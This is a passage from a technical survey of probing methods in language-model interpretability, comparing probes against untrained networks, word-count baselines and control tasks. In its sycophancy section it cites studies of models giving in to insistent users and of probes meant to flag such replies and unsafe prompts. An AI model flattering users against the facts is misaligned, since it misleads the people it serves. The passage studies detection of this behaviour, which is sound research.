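The place-name and sentiment experiments used different comparison networks, so they tested different things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several possible comparison networks and recommends that researchers report which one they chose.

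| Comparison | What it keeps from the trained network | What a margin over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the division of text into tokens | Training made the variable easier to read |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Also the learned vector for each token | The trained blocks leave the variable easier to read than random blocks would |
| One block random | Every other block | The trained weights of that block help to make the variable readable |
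| Earlier checkpoint | The initial weights and the training so far | Later training made the variable easier to read |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Single coordinates line up with the variable |

Rotating the activations is not a useful control for an ordinary linear probe. Rotating the probe's weights the same way leaves every prediction and the usual penalty on large weights unchanged, so a new probe trained on the rotated activations gets the same score as before. Rotation is a serious test only of claims about individual neurons or coordinates.

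Whether the untrained network keeps the trained embeddings makes a large difference, because embeddings also hold much of what a model learns about words. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for 175 word categories, such as animals, emotions and professions, in the positive and negative signs of a model's numbers. Nearly every category stood out clearly in the embedding matrices of four language models, before any layer had run. Keeping the trained embeddings is right for testing a claim about what the layers compute, but it would be a mistake for testing the claim that a model learned geography by reading, because Pythia's 45% at the embeddings is part of what the model learned. Only a comparison with a fully random network includes that part in the measured effect of training.

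"Random weights" can also refer to different baselines. Heap and colleagues compared Pythia's actual starting weights, which its developers published, with random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix. On several of their measures, the matched weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the starting weights did. They suspect this is due to the size of the weights, which training changes a great deal. The choice of initialisation can determine whether an untrained model scores above chance. Ware describes earlier work in which untrained language models predicted brain scans of people reading or listening about half as well as the noise in the scans allowed. Hosseini and colleagues later found that prediction fell to chance when they initialised the first layer of an untrained GPT-2 with a simple normal distribution.

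Partly trained checkpoints show when a variable becomes easier to read. Rubin and colleagues followed the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The added vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and the probe again had to identify which of nine sentences had received it. On the untrained model the probe scored 37.2%, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. It scored 98.3% after 8.4 billion tokens of training and 99.1% on the released model, so almost all the improvement came early. The researchers chose this setting after looking at many others, so the curve may be steeper than a typical one. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) compares datasets in a similar way, and reports that two kinds of moral contrast become readable 4,000 training steps apart with the same model and probing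 procedure.

A late checkpoint is a more demanding comparison than an early one. If Rubin and colleagues had compared the released model only with the checkpoint at 8.4 billion tokens, they would have found a margin of 0.8 percentage points and might have thought that training hardly mattered.

### Whether a high untrained score counts against the trained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the relevant measure is how much higher a probe scores on the trained model than on a random one, because comparing the probe only with guessing confuses structure the model computed with structure already in the input. In practice, A S and colleagues go further and do not interpret any high probe score on their network as acquired knowledge.

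If we accept Pimentel and colleagues' argument from the data-processing inequality, a high score from an untrained network is unsurprising. On that view, the score shows that the variable is easy to recover from this kind of input through this kind of architecture, but it doesn't make the variable any less decodable from the trained network's activations. A probe can still read parts of speech from BERT's early layers, and someone building a monitor could still use those layers.

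The two sides disagree mainly about which claim the score was meant to support, and less about the facts. A high score on an untrained network is strong evidence against inferring, from a probe's success alone, that training put the variable there. Training may still have done so, because probes on the trained and untrained networks may succeed for different reasons. Suppose the variable is whether a word is a past-tense verb. With random embeddings, "strolled" is no closer to "walked" than to "banana", so a probe on an untrained network can recognise only the words in its training examples. A trained network may place past-tense verbs together, which would let a probe classify verbs that were not in its training examples. Both probes could still score 90% on a random split, where most words appear in both the training and test sets.

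We could tell them apart with a split that keeps the test words out of the training set, at least for single-token words. A S and colleagues ran their trained network on a similar split, in which no test molecule shared its core structure with a training molecule, and its scores hardly changed. They did not run the untrained network on that split, though they expect it to do as well there too. Until someone tests this, the claim that training added almost nothing holds only for the random split.

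When an untrained network already scores 0.996, training can barely raise the score, however much it reorganises the activations. A harder target, fewer training examples for the probe, or a measure such as description length could still reveal an improvement. Selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang define as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels assigned to words, might also separate trained representations from random ones.

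A high probe score on an untrained network does not show that the trained network ignores the variable. Training can teach later layers to read information that was available from the start. After OLMo 3 had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe could locate the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model was right only 11.1% of the time, exactly chance, when asked which sentence had changed. The released model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, although the probe's score had barely risen. Comparing probe scores would have missed almost all of this improvement in the model's ability to report the location.

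## Whether the input alone would predict the variable as well

The researcher with the 1,000 invented sentences can also test a classifier that doesn't use the network. She counts how often each word appears in each sentence, fits a logistic regression to these counts for the same 800 training sentences, and scores it on the same 200 test sentences. Words such as "was", "walked" and "yesterday" indicate the past tense, so this classifier might well get 170 of the 200 right, or 85%. The probe's 90% would then be 40 points above guessing but only 5 points above this classifier.

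Her word counter is an input-only baseline, a predictor that uses the raw input or simple features of it, but not the network's activations. Such baselines vary widely in strength, so a probe's margin over the baseline depends on which one the researcher picks.

### From text length to sentence embeddings

The simplest baseline uses only the length of the text. It is competitive with a probe on the activations for some targets, such as whether a model's code will be correct, but useless for many others.

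A bag-of-words baseline sees which words occur and how often, but not their order. TF-IDF, the usual version, multiplies the count of each word $t$ by

$$\log \frac{N}{n_t},$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $n_t$ the number that contain the word. In 1,000 sentences, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of 0, and a word that occurs in ten gets about 4.6. (Software libraries use slightly different formulas.) A logistic regression then learns how strongly each word points to each label.

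N-gram baselines count short sequences of words or characters. Word pairs distinguish "not happy" from "happy". Character sequences can pick up the ending "-ed", so a classifier trained on "walked" but not "strolled" may still classify "strolled" as past tense.

A probe on the network's own embedding layer is a borderline case, because it uses trained weights but no context. It can do better than word counts because training may have given related words similar vectors, so examples containing "furious" can help the probe classify texts containing "livid". A baseline that uses a separate sentence-embedding model goes further. The researcher uses this second trained network to turn each whole text into a single vector, then fits a classifier to those vectors.

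| Baseline | What it uses | What a margin over it could still come from |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | Number of characters or tokens | Almost anything, including single words |
| Bag of words, TF-IDF | Which words occur, and how often | Word order, or similarity between words |
| N-grams | Short sequences of words or characters | Words further apart, or similarity between words |
| Embedding layer, averaged over tokens | A learned vector for each token | Word order and context |
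| Sentence-embedding model | The whole text, through another network | Differences in size and training between the two networks |

This order of strength is only rough, since n-grams capture some word order and embeddings capture some meaning. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared several of these baselines on XSTest, a set of 450 harmful and harmless prompts. XSTest uses the same alarming words in both classes, so a request to kill a person has a harmless counterpart about killing a Python process. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.508, no better than guessing. Single words reached 0.679, single words and word pairs together reached 0.680, and sequences of three to five characters reached 0.728. Probes on four base models scored between 0.878 and 0.931. A researcher who compared the probes only with length would have reported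 about twice the margin they had over character sequences.

### Ten emotions in a small Llama model

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, asked how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, represents a speaker's emotion. They took 4,000 short descriptions of situations from a crowdsourced dataset, 400 for each of ten emotions. Some descriptions name the feeling or nearly do ("I was scared when I saw a mountain lion"), while others only imply it ("Someone broke my window with a soccer ball", labelled "angry"). They averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of a description, trained a probe for each layer on 80% of the descriptions, and held out the other 800. They chose layer 11 by cross-validation on the training descriptions.

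| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% | 80 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% | 85 |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 54.5% | 436 |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% | 437 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% | 509 |

The probe's accuracy is about 54 points higher than guessing and 9 points higher than a word counter's. It labelled 429 more descriptions correctly than guessing would, and the word counter achieved five sixths of that gain. The shuffled labels don't help to explain this, because they show that the probe needs a real relation between descriptions and labels, and word counts are also related to the labels.

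The 9-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 800 test descriptions, the difference between two accuracies of this size has a standard error of at most about 2.5 points. However, Bollepally and colleagues used only one model and one random split.

The two text baselines tie because the probe on the embedding layer is itself a kind of bag-of-words classifier. Its input, the averaged token embeddings, is a projection of the word counts, as in the untrained networks. Llama's learned word vectors gave the probe no measurable advantage over raw counts, which suggests that the extra 9 points come from processing in the first eleven blocks. Neither baseline uses word order, so an n-gram classifier might recover some of those points, and a sentence-embedding model might recover all of them.

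The margin also varied between pairs of emotions. A probe distinguished "furious" from "grateful" with 98.0% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for TF-IDF. For "afraid" and "terrified", the probe scored 60.3% and TF-IDF 61.4%, so the activations had no advantage on one of the finest distinctions.

A smaller experiment in the study is better evidence that emotion is easier to extract from the activations than from word counts. With 80 training descriptions per emotion, the probe reached 58.7%, more than TF-IDF achieved with 320. A classifier using word counts has to learn the significance of every word from the labelled examples, whereas a simpler rule works on the activations.

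### When the words mislead

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested the same probes on ordinary text and on text designed to make a classifier based on word counts fail. They trained the probes to predict whether a user's request to an AI assistant needs outside information, whether it needs any computation, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. The three yes-or-no answers give eight combinations. The probes used activations at the last token of each request, before the model had written anything.

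On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three answers right 94.0% of the time. The baselines scored 83.3% with word counts, 86.0% with n-grams, and 84.1% with a classifier on E5, a sentence-embedding model, so the probes beat the best baseline by 8 points. A second set contained 220 misleading requests. One states how many cables a report named "Current Stock" lists and then asks for that number, so the title suggests a look-up that isn't needed. On these requests the probes scored 60.5% and the three baselines between 35.9% and 38.6%, a margin of 22 points over the best baseline.

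The activations evidently contain information about the requests beyond the words' usual associations. But the probes also lost 34 points between the two sets, either because they too relied partly on the usual wording or because the misleading requests are harder for any method. Choo and colleagues had language models write and screen these requests, and describe the set as a targeted stress test, not an exhaustive one.

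E5 encodes whole sentences but did no better than word counts. A comparison with E5 is also harder to interpret because E5 is a far smaller network than Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the margin between them may come from the larger model's additional training. That would matter little for choosing a monitor, but a good deal for the claim that tool use gives language models a special representation of such demands.

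Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, ran a similar check on written-out mathematical reasoning. They divided the text into passages, had GPT-5 label each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, and trained classifiers to predict the labels. For Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC was 0.718 for a classifier given only a passage's position, 0.849 for one given word counts and 0.937 for one given activations. When the researchers kept only passages containing words typical of another operation, the activation classifier still reached 0.919.

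### A baseline needs the same text

Sycophancy is a less favourable case for probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) stages conversations in which the assistant contradicts a user, the user insists, and the model being studied replies. GPT-5 labelled each conversation by whether the model gave in. The researchers probed the activation at the end of each conversation and fitted TF-IDF to the reply.

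| Model | Subject of the dispute | Probe AUROC | TF-IDF AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Fact | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fact | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Replies that give in tend to contain phrases such as "You're right to push back", which helps explain why word counts do well. Each test set had about 100 conversations, so a single AUROC near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03. Averaging over five random splits makes the scores steadier, but the margins for Gemma are still too small to support any claim about its activations. Baez and colleagues accept that the Gemma probe may rely partly on surface features, and see some additional information in Llama's activations.

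Even the 0.08 margin for Llama may arise only because the final activation can draw on the whole conversation, while TF-IDF used only the reply. If Llama gives in more readily on some topics, a probe could use the topic of the user's messages to predict whether it gave in. The same problem may affect the comparison by Jeong and colleagues, where the activations carry information from all the earlier reasoning but the word counts appear to cover only the passage. A margin shows that the network has processed the text usefully only if the baseline received all the text that the activation could draw on.

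### Harmful requests and a change of target

Cheng Wang and colleagues reported a stronger negative result in *False Sense of Security* (2026). According to Tsatsos, they found that probes for malicious prompts relied on instructional phrasing and trigger words, that simple classifiers based on word counts performed as well as the probes, and that both failed on new kinds of data.

His own results partly support this. After training the probes and the text classifier on XSTest, he tested them on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts also sound harmful but come from other authors, who used a different method. The text classifier's AUROC was 0.640, and the four probes scored 0.669, 0.702, 0.747 and 0.840. The smallest margin over the text classifier was 0.03, compared with at least 0.15 on XSTest. At their default threshold, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts. The XSTest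 margin showed that the activations distinguish two uses of "kill", but not that the probes had found a general direction for harm. The OR-Bench results suggest that the probes respond partly to whether a request *sounds* harmful.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested Wang and colleagues' objection on another target. They studied safety classifiers, which are language models that label a prompt and its reply as safe or unsafe, and probed the classifiers' activations to predict whether the label was wrong under a stated policy. The most important measure in practice is how many unsafe texts the probe catches after the classifier has passed them. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of these texts. Predictions from TF-IDF n-grams of the same prompts and replies caught between 3% and 59% across twelve comparisons,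 and fewer than the probe in every one.

This narrows the objection but does not refute it. The n-gram classifier had to find unsafe texts among those that a safety classifier had already passed, and these presumably contain few obvious trigger words. Sandoval and Topcu also trained and tested on the same datasets in this comparison, so the result does not address the failure on new data.

### Targets that depend on the model

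The emotion in a description or the harm in a prompt is a property of the text, but whether a model will refuse a question also depends on the model. A text classifier has to learn how the model behaves from labelled examples, whereas the model's activations already reflect its weights. Probes on activations should therefore outperform text classifiers by a larger margin on targets that depend on the model, and Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found this in some cases.

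Kazei asked three small models 784 factual questions and probed the activations at the last token of each question. He compared each probe with four baselines: TF-IDF, simple features of the question such as its length and any year it mentions, those features plus the subject area, and all of these plus a difficulty label he had assigned in advance. The last baseline is stricter than an input-only one, because the difficulty label is not in the text. He reported the probe's margin over whichever baseline did best.

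When the target was whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer, the probe beat the text baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the margin was only 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test folds. Llama refused 97.5% of the questions it failed to answer correctly about events after its training data, so a recent year in the question was nearly enough to predict a refusal. The small margin reflects this predictable policy and doesn't show that Llama's activations contain little information about refusal. On two other sets of questions, which depend less on recent events, a refusal probe beat the text baseline by 18 to 25 points.

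The pattern was the opposite for whether an answer would be correct. Qwen's margin was 2.4 points on Kazei's questions. On PopQA, a public set of factual questions, Qwen's margin was 4.4 points and Llama's was 24.9. Kazei argues that a model must encode a coming refusal somewhere because it computes the refusal itself, but that it need not represent correctness, which is a relation between the answer and the world. Llama may represent correctness anyway because, as he points out, its developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

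### When activations contain the neighbouring words

All these margins compare a probe with a separate text classifier. But a probe can also work much like a text classifier that reads its words from the activations. Jenny Kunz and Marco Kuhlmann raised this possibility in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (2020). ("Linear" here refers to the order of words along the line, and has nothing to do with linear probes.)

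Classifiers trained to name a word's *neighbours* from the activation at that word alone have shown that these activations contain a good deal of information about exactly which words are nearby. Many standard probing targets can largely be predicted from this information. A word between "the" and "of" is probably a noun, and a word after "to" is often an infinitive. A probe that adds up a weight for the previous word, the word itself and the next word could therefore label parts of speech quite well, even if the network had not learned any grammar.

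The same could happen with tense. In "Yesterday they put the cups away", the form "put" might be past or present. If attention has copied "yesterday" into the activation at "put", a probe can learn to associate that trace with the label "past". The probe would then score well at "put" and beat any baseline that sees only that word, even if the network has not combined the two words to work out the tense.

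This argument calls for a baseline that also uses the neighbouring words, such as n-grams around the probed position. Kunz and Kuhlmann, however, thought that strong baselines and simple probes help to estimate how hard a task is to learn, but do not justify conclusions about what kind of linguistic structure the activations contain.

### Measuring what activations add to a baseline

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's also hides whether the two succeed on the same examples. John Hewitt, Kawin Ethayarajh, Percy Liang and Christopher Manning addressed this problem in *Conditional Probing* (2021), building on usable information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues had defined the year before.

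Usable information is the information that a chosen kind of predictor can extract. Let $\mathcal V$ be a set of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions. For a target $T$ and activations $R$, define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(T \mid R)\big].$$

This is the lowest average number of bits that any permitted predictor still needs to state the target once it has the activations. If $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the number needed without any features, the usable information in the activations is

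$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R).$$

Conditional probing gives the predictor the baseline's features $B$ first, and asks how many more bits the activations save:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, R).$$

The researcher trains one probe on the baseline's features and another on those features concatenated with the activations. The difference between their average losses on test data, in bits, estimates the gain from adding the activations.

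Suppose half the sentences in a dataset have a main verb like "walk", whose form reveals the tense, and half have one like "put", whose form does not. Each half is evenly split between past and present. The baseline's only input is the main verb. The activations come from a late layer that encodes the tense of the "put" sentences, inferred from context, but no longer encodes the form of the other verbs.

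| Bits needed to state the tense | Verb alone | Activations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "walk" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentences with "put" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The verb and the activations each leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the variable, and each would allow 75% accuracy, so the ordinary margin is zero. The conditional gain from adding the activations to the verb is 0.5 bits, because together they determine the variable. If a layer only copied the verb, both the margin and the conditional gain would be zero.

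With unlimited data, the gain is at least as large as the margin in bits. A logistic regression that receives both sets of features can give zero weight to the baseline's features, so $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, R)$ cannot exceed $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$. With limited data, the larger probe may overfit and lose some of this advantage. The 9 points in the emotion study come from comparing two separate classifiers, and may therefore understate what Llama's activations add to word counts.

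Hewitt and colleagues used word embeddings without context as their baseline and found that properties such as part of speech are accessible in deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested. A plausible reason is that deeper layers lose some information about the word's identity, which lowers an ordinary probe's score, but keep the information that came from its context.

The result still depends on the choice of $\mathcal V$. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, show that two models with the same outputs can have final-layer activations that differ by an invertible linear map and a shift. They argue that a family of probes should therefore stay the same under such changes, and prove that the only suitable families with a limited number of parameters are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree one. Probes of degree two, which can multiply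 two readings of the activations, raised the AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 points on a task about agreement between tokens in Pythia models. Comparing a quadratic probe with a linear text classifier would mean attributing the probe's own multiplications to the network, so the probe and the classifier should use the same family.

### Whether a strong enough baseline always wins

By the data-processing inequality, activations cannot contain more information about the target than the input does. So if a probe on the activations outperforms a baseline on the input, that seems to show only that the researcher chose a weak baseline, and that a stronger one would have matched or beaten the probe.

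If an input-only baseline can be any function of the text, no probe can beat every baseline, because the network's layers and the probe together are also a function of the text. In the emotion study, for example, the first eleven blocks of the Llama model and the fitted probe together map text to emotion labels, and that function scores exactly 63.6%. Counting such functions as baselines would make the comparison worthless for every network and every target, including cases where the network has plainly done useful work.

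The conclusion no longer follows once the predictors are limited, because processing can increase *usable* information. The sentences about cities in the discussion of XOR are an example. If the four combinations of the two input variables are equally common, those variables alone give a logistic regression zero bits of usable information about whether a sentence is true. After one neuron combines them, the regression has one bit, because a linear rule can now use information that was already in the inputs.

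Beating a weak baseline therefore supports only the claim that, with that many training examples, a simple rule can predict the target better from the activations than from the baseline's features. Beating a baseline that uses only text length is almost no evidence about the network. Beating n-grams that cover the same text suggests that the network links distant words or recognises similar meanings, but both abilities could help predict many targets and need not amount to a representation of this one.

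If a probe only matches or barely beats word counts at detecting replies that give in to a user, Gemma may well still represent giving in, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it does. Someone who only wants to detect such replies could count words instead of reading activations, at least while the replies keep their usual phrasing.

Testing on text where the baseline's cues are misleading is often more informative than building stronger baselines for ordinary text. Choo and colleagues' three baselines scored within 3 points of one another on ordinary requests, but the probe's margin over the best of them nearly tripled on misleading requests. However, a single test set of this kind covers only the cues its designers thought of. XSTest controls for alarming words, yet the probes that did well on it still flagged about a third of OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

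## What random labels for each word measure

If an activation encodes which word the network is processing, a probe with enough parameters can memorize a label for each word, such as "determiner" for "the" and "proper noun" for "Paris". Hewitt and Liang measure how well a probe can do this by giving it a task it can solve only by memorizing.

### Building a control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 tags. The control task takes four steps:

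1. List every word type in the text. A word type is a distinct word, so "walk" is one type however often it occurs.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, giving each tag the same probability as its share of the real tags.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

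A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, which gives each word one random label in every context. For instance, the real tag of "walk" is verb in "they walk home" and noun in "a long walk". If the random draw for "walk" was "preposition", the control task labels it a preposition in both. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with that, so the probe has to identify the word and use a memorised label.

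It can recall tags only for words that it saw in training. If a share $u$ of the test tokens are words that never occur in the training data, and guessing gets a share $g$ of those right, the highest accuracy one can expect on the control task is

$$(1-u) + u\,g.$$

With 3% unseen words and 13% correct guesses, the ceiling would be 97.4%.

Hewitt and Liang also probed for dependency edges, where the probe has to identify the word on which a given word depends grammatically. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word.

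### What Hewitt and Liang found

They ran these tests on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that has one layer of word vectors without context and two layers above it that use context. These are the part-of-speech results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
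| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Reporting only the 97.3% would not have shown that the probe could learn arbitrary tags almost as well.

Dropout, which randomly sets some of the probe's values to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time. It did not reliably raise selectivity, and here slightly lowered it. Early stopping also had little effect on the selectivity of part-of-speech probes. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights all raised selectivity, but only at some settings.

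Low selectivity shows that a probe *could* have memorised the real tags, not that it did. Memorising works rather well on real tags. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov repeated the experiment in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, and a probe on ELMo's context-free word vectors got 93.7% of the real tags right, so only the last few points of a 97% score require context.

Choosing a probe is harder for dependency edges. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. Its extra 3.3 points on the real task may reflect information about sentence structure that the bilinear probe cannot extract, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may prefer the less selective probe in that case.

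### Ranking the layers

Earlier studies had found that part of speech was slightly easier to decode from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang confirmed this with a linear probe, but selectivity was higher on the second layer. They also tested an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. (The figures for random tags follow from the other two columns.)

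| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses it to predict the real tags. The figures are consistent with this: from the first layer to the second, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the random ones, so the whole gain in selectivity comes from poorer memorisation. The gain is evidence that a probe on the second layer relies less on recognising words, but not that the layer contains more information about parts of speech.

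Selectivity is more useful in the comparison with the untrained network, where it shows a difference that accuracy doesn't. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.1% of the real tags right on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer. On the second layer, the probe reached nearly the same accuracy while relying less on word identity, so it presumably used something that training had added.

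### Why even a linear probe can memorise

A linear probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many arbitrary labellings a linear rule can reproduce, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. There are $2^p$ ways to give each of $p$ points one of two labels. Suppose the points lie in $N$ dimensions and no $N$ of them are linearly dependent. Let $C(p,N)$ be the number of labellings for which some hyperplane through the origin (the $N$-dimensional equivalent of a plane) separates the points with one label from the rest.

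Now add a point. If a separating hyperplane for the old points can pass through the new one, a tiny tilt puts the new point on either side, and the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. If not, it gives rise to one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p,N-1)$ of the old labellings count twice:

$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1).$$

Applying this repeatedly gives

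$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

The constant $b$ in a probe adds one dimension, because the hyperplane no longer has to pass through the origin. For the four corners of a square, $N$ is therefore 3, and a line can produce $2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are XOR and its opposite.

When there are no more points than dimensions, a linear rule can fit every labelling. With twice as many points as dimensions, it can fit exactly half of them, and in high dimensions the fraction drops abruptly around that point. The tense probe from the worked example has 768 weights and a constant, so $N = 769$. It could fit 99.99% of all labellings of 1,400 examples, half the labellings of 1,538, and about one in 24,000 labellings of 1,700. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear rule at two random examples per adjustable weight. The tense probe has 800 training sentences,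 far fewer than its capacity of 1,538.

In a control task, unlike in most settings, fitting random labels on training examples helps on test examples, because most test tokens are words that also occur in the training data. If the activations for a word resemble one another, the probe only has to fit one label for each word type, rather than an independent label for each of the 950,000 training tokens. A small number of common words make up most of any English text, so a probe that has learned the labels of a couple of thousand words can get most test tokens right. Cover's formula can't predict the 71.2%, because it assumes two labels and points in no special arrangement, but it makes such a figure unsurprising for activations of 1,024 numbers.

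### The case against weak probes

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controls, but they object to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, and a tagger has to decide which from the sentence. A control task gives the word the same random label in every sentence, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a linguistic problem. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the word's label from the training data, or the most common label if the word is new.

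They also object to choosing probes by selectivity, because this rewards probes for memorising poorly. Speakers memorise too, most obviously when they learn words. If the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain, the more accurate probe always gives the better estimate.

Hewitt and Liang noticed that their probe with a hidden layer often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "-s" as plural, such as "Systems" in a company's name. They suspect that the activations represented "proper noun" and "plural ending" separately and that the probe combined them. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the probe with a hidden layer was more accurate overall, so the linear probe must misread the activations more often.

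That reply is right about the total amount of information. It matters less to someone who wants to know how the network represents the information, because for that purpose a combination that the probe computed itself is a measurement error, even when it improves the score.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues' alternative keeps the real labels and changes the probe's input. A control function $\mathbf c$ turns the activations $R$ into something that carries less information about the target $T$. Their main choice recovers the word from the activation, discards the context and substitutes a fixed vector for that word. They call the information lost in this way the gain. It equals the number of extra bits that someone needs to state the target when given $\mathbf c(R)$ instead of $R$:

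$$\mathcal G = H(T \mid \mathbf c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

Multilingual BERT's 0.16-bit advantage over fastText on English parts of speech is an estimated gain of this kind. The estimate was positive in only five of the eleven languages tested. Dependency labels, such as "subject" or "object", are more sensitive to context, and for these the gain was positive in all eleven languages. It was largest in English, where fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45.

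In practice, this is a comparison with an input-only baseline that sees a single word. Pimentel and colleagues concede that, with perfect probes, the gain would describe the language, such as English or Basque, rather than the network. It would measure how much information the rest of the sentence adds to the word itself.

### A partial reconciliation

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two proposals are closer than they look. They start from a formula for the probe's average loss in bits:

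$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q).$$

The last term is the number of extra bits due to the probe's probabilities $q$ differing from the true ones $p$. A low loss can come from informative activations, which make $I(T;R)$ large, or from a probe that has learned the task well, which makes the last term small. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that Hewitt and Liang's distinction between these two explanations is valid after all.

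This is only half a defence, because a probe can fail to extract information from the activations but can't supply any that they lack.

Zhu and Rudzicz then show that a margin over a control task, measured in bits instead of accuracy, equals $I(T;R)$ plus an error that depends on how well the probe fits the two tasks. The gain over a control function has an error of almost the same form, so the two methods should select similar probes. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. But in Hewitt and Liang's control task the word determines the label, so an activation that identifies the word also identifies the label. A perfect probe with unlimited data would make no errors on the random tags and some on the real ones, since the context does not always determine the real tag. Its margin would be zero or negative, however much information about grammar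 the activations contained.

The experiments also give only weak support to the claim of equivalence. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 settings and ranked the settings by each criterion. The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. Correlations this low mainly show that the ranking depends on how one measures it, although Belinkov's review calls the two criteria almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

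### Measuring the effort in bits

Voita and Titov avoid choosing between weak and strong probes by counting what a probe has to learn against it. Their variational code does this directly, by including the probe's description in the total code length. Their online code does it without transmitting the probe's weights.

Imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels of the first 0.1% of the examples without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on those examples. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block of labels, which costs few bits where the predictions are good. Both retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. If $t_i$ is the number of examples sent after block $i$, and there are $S$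 blocks, the total is

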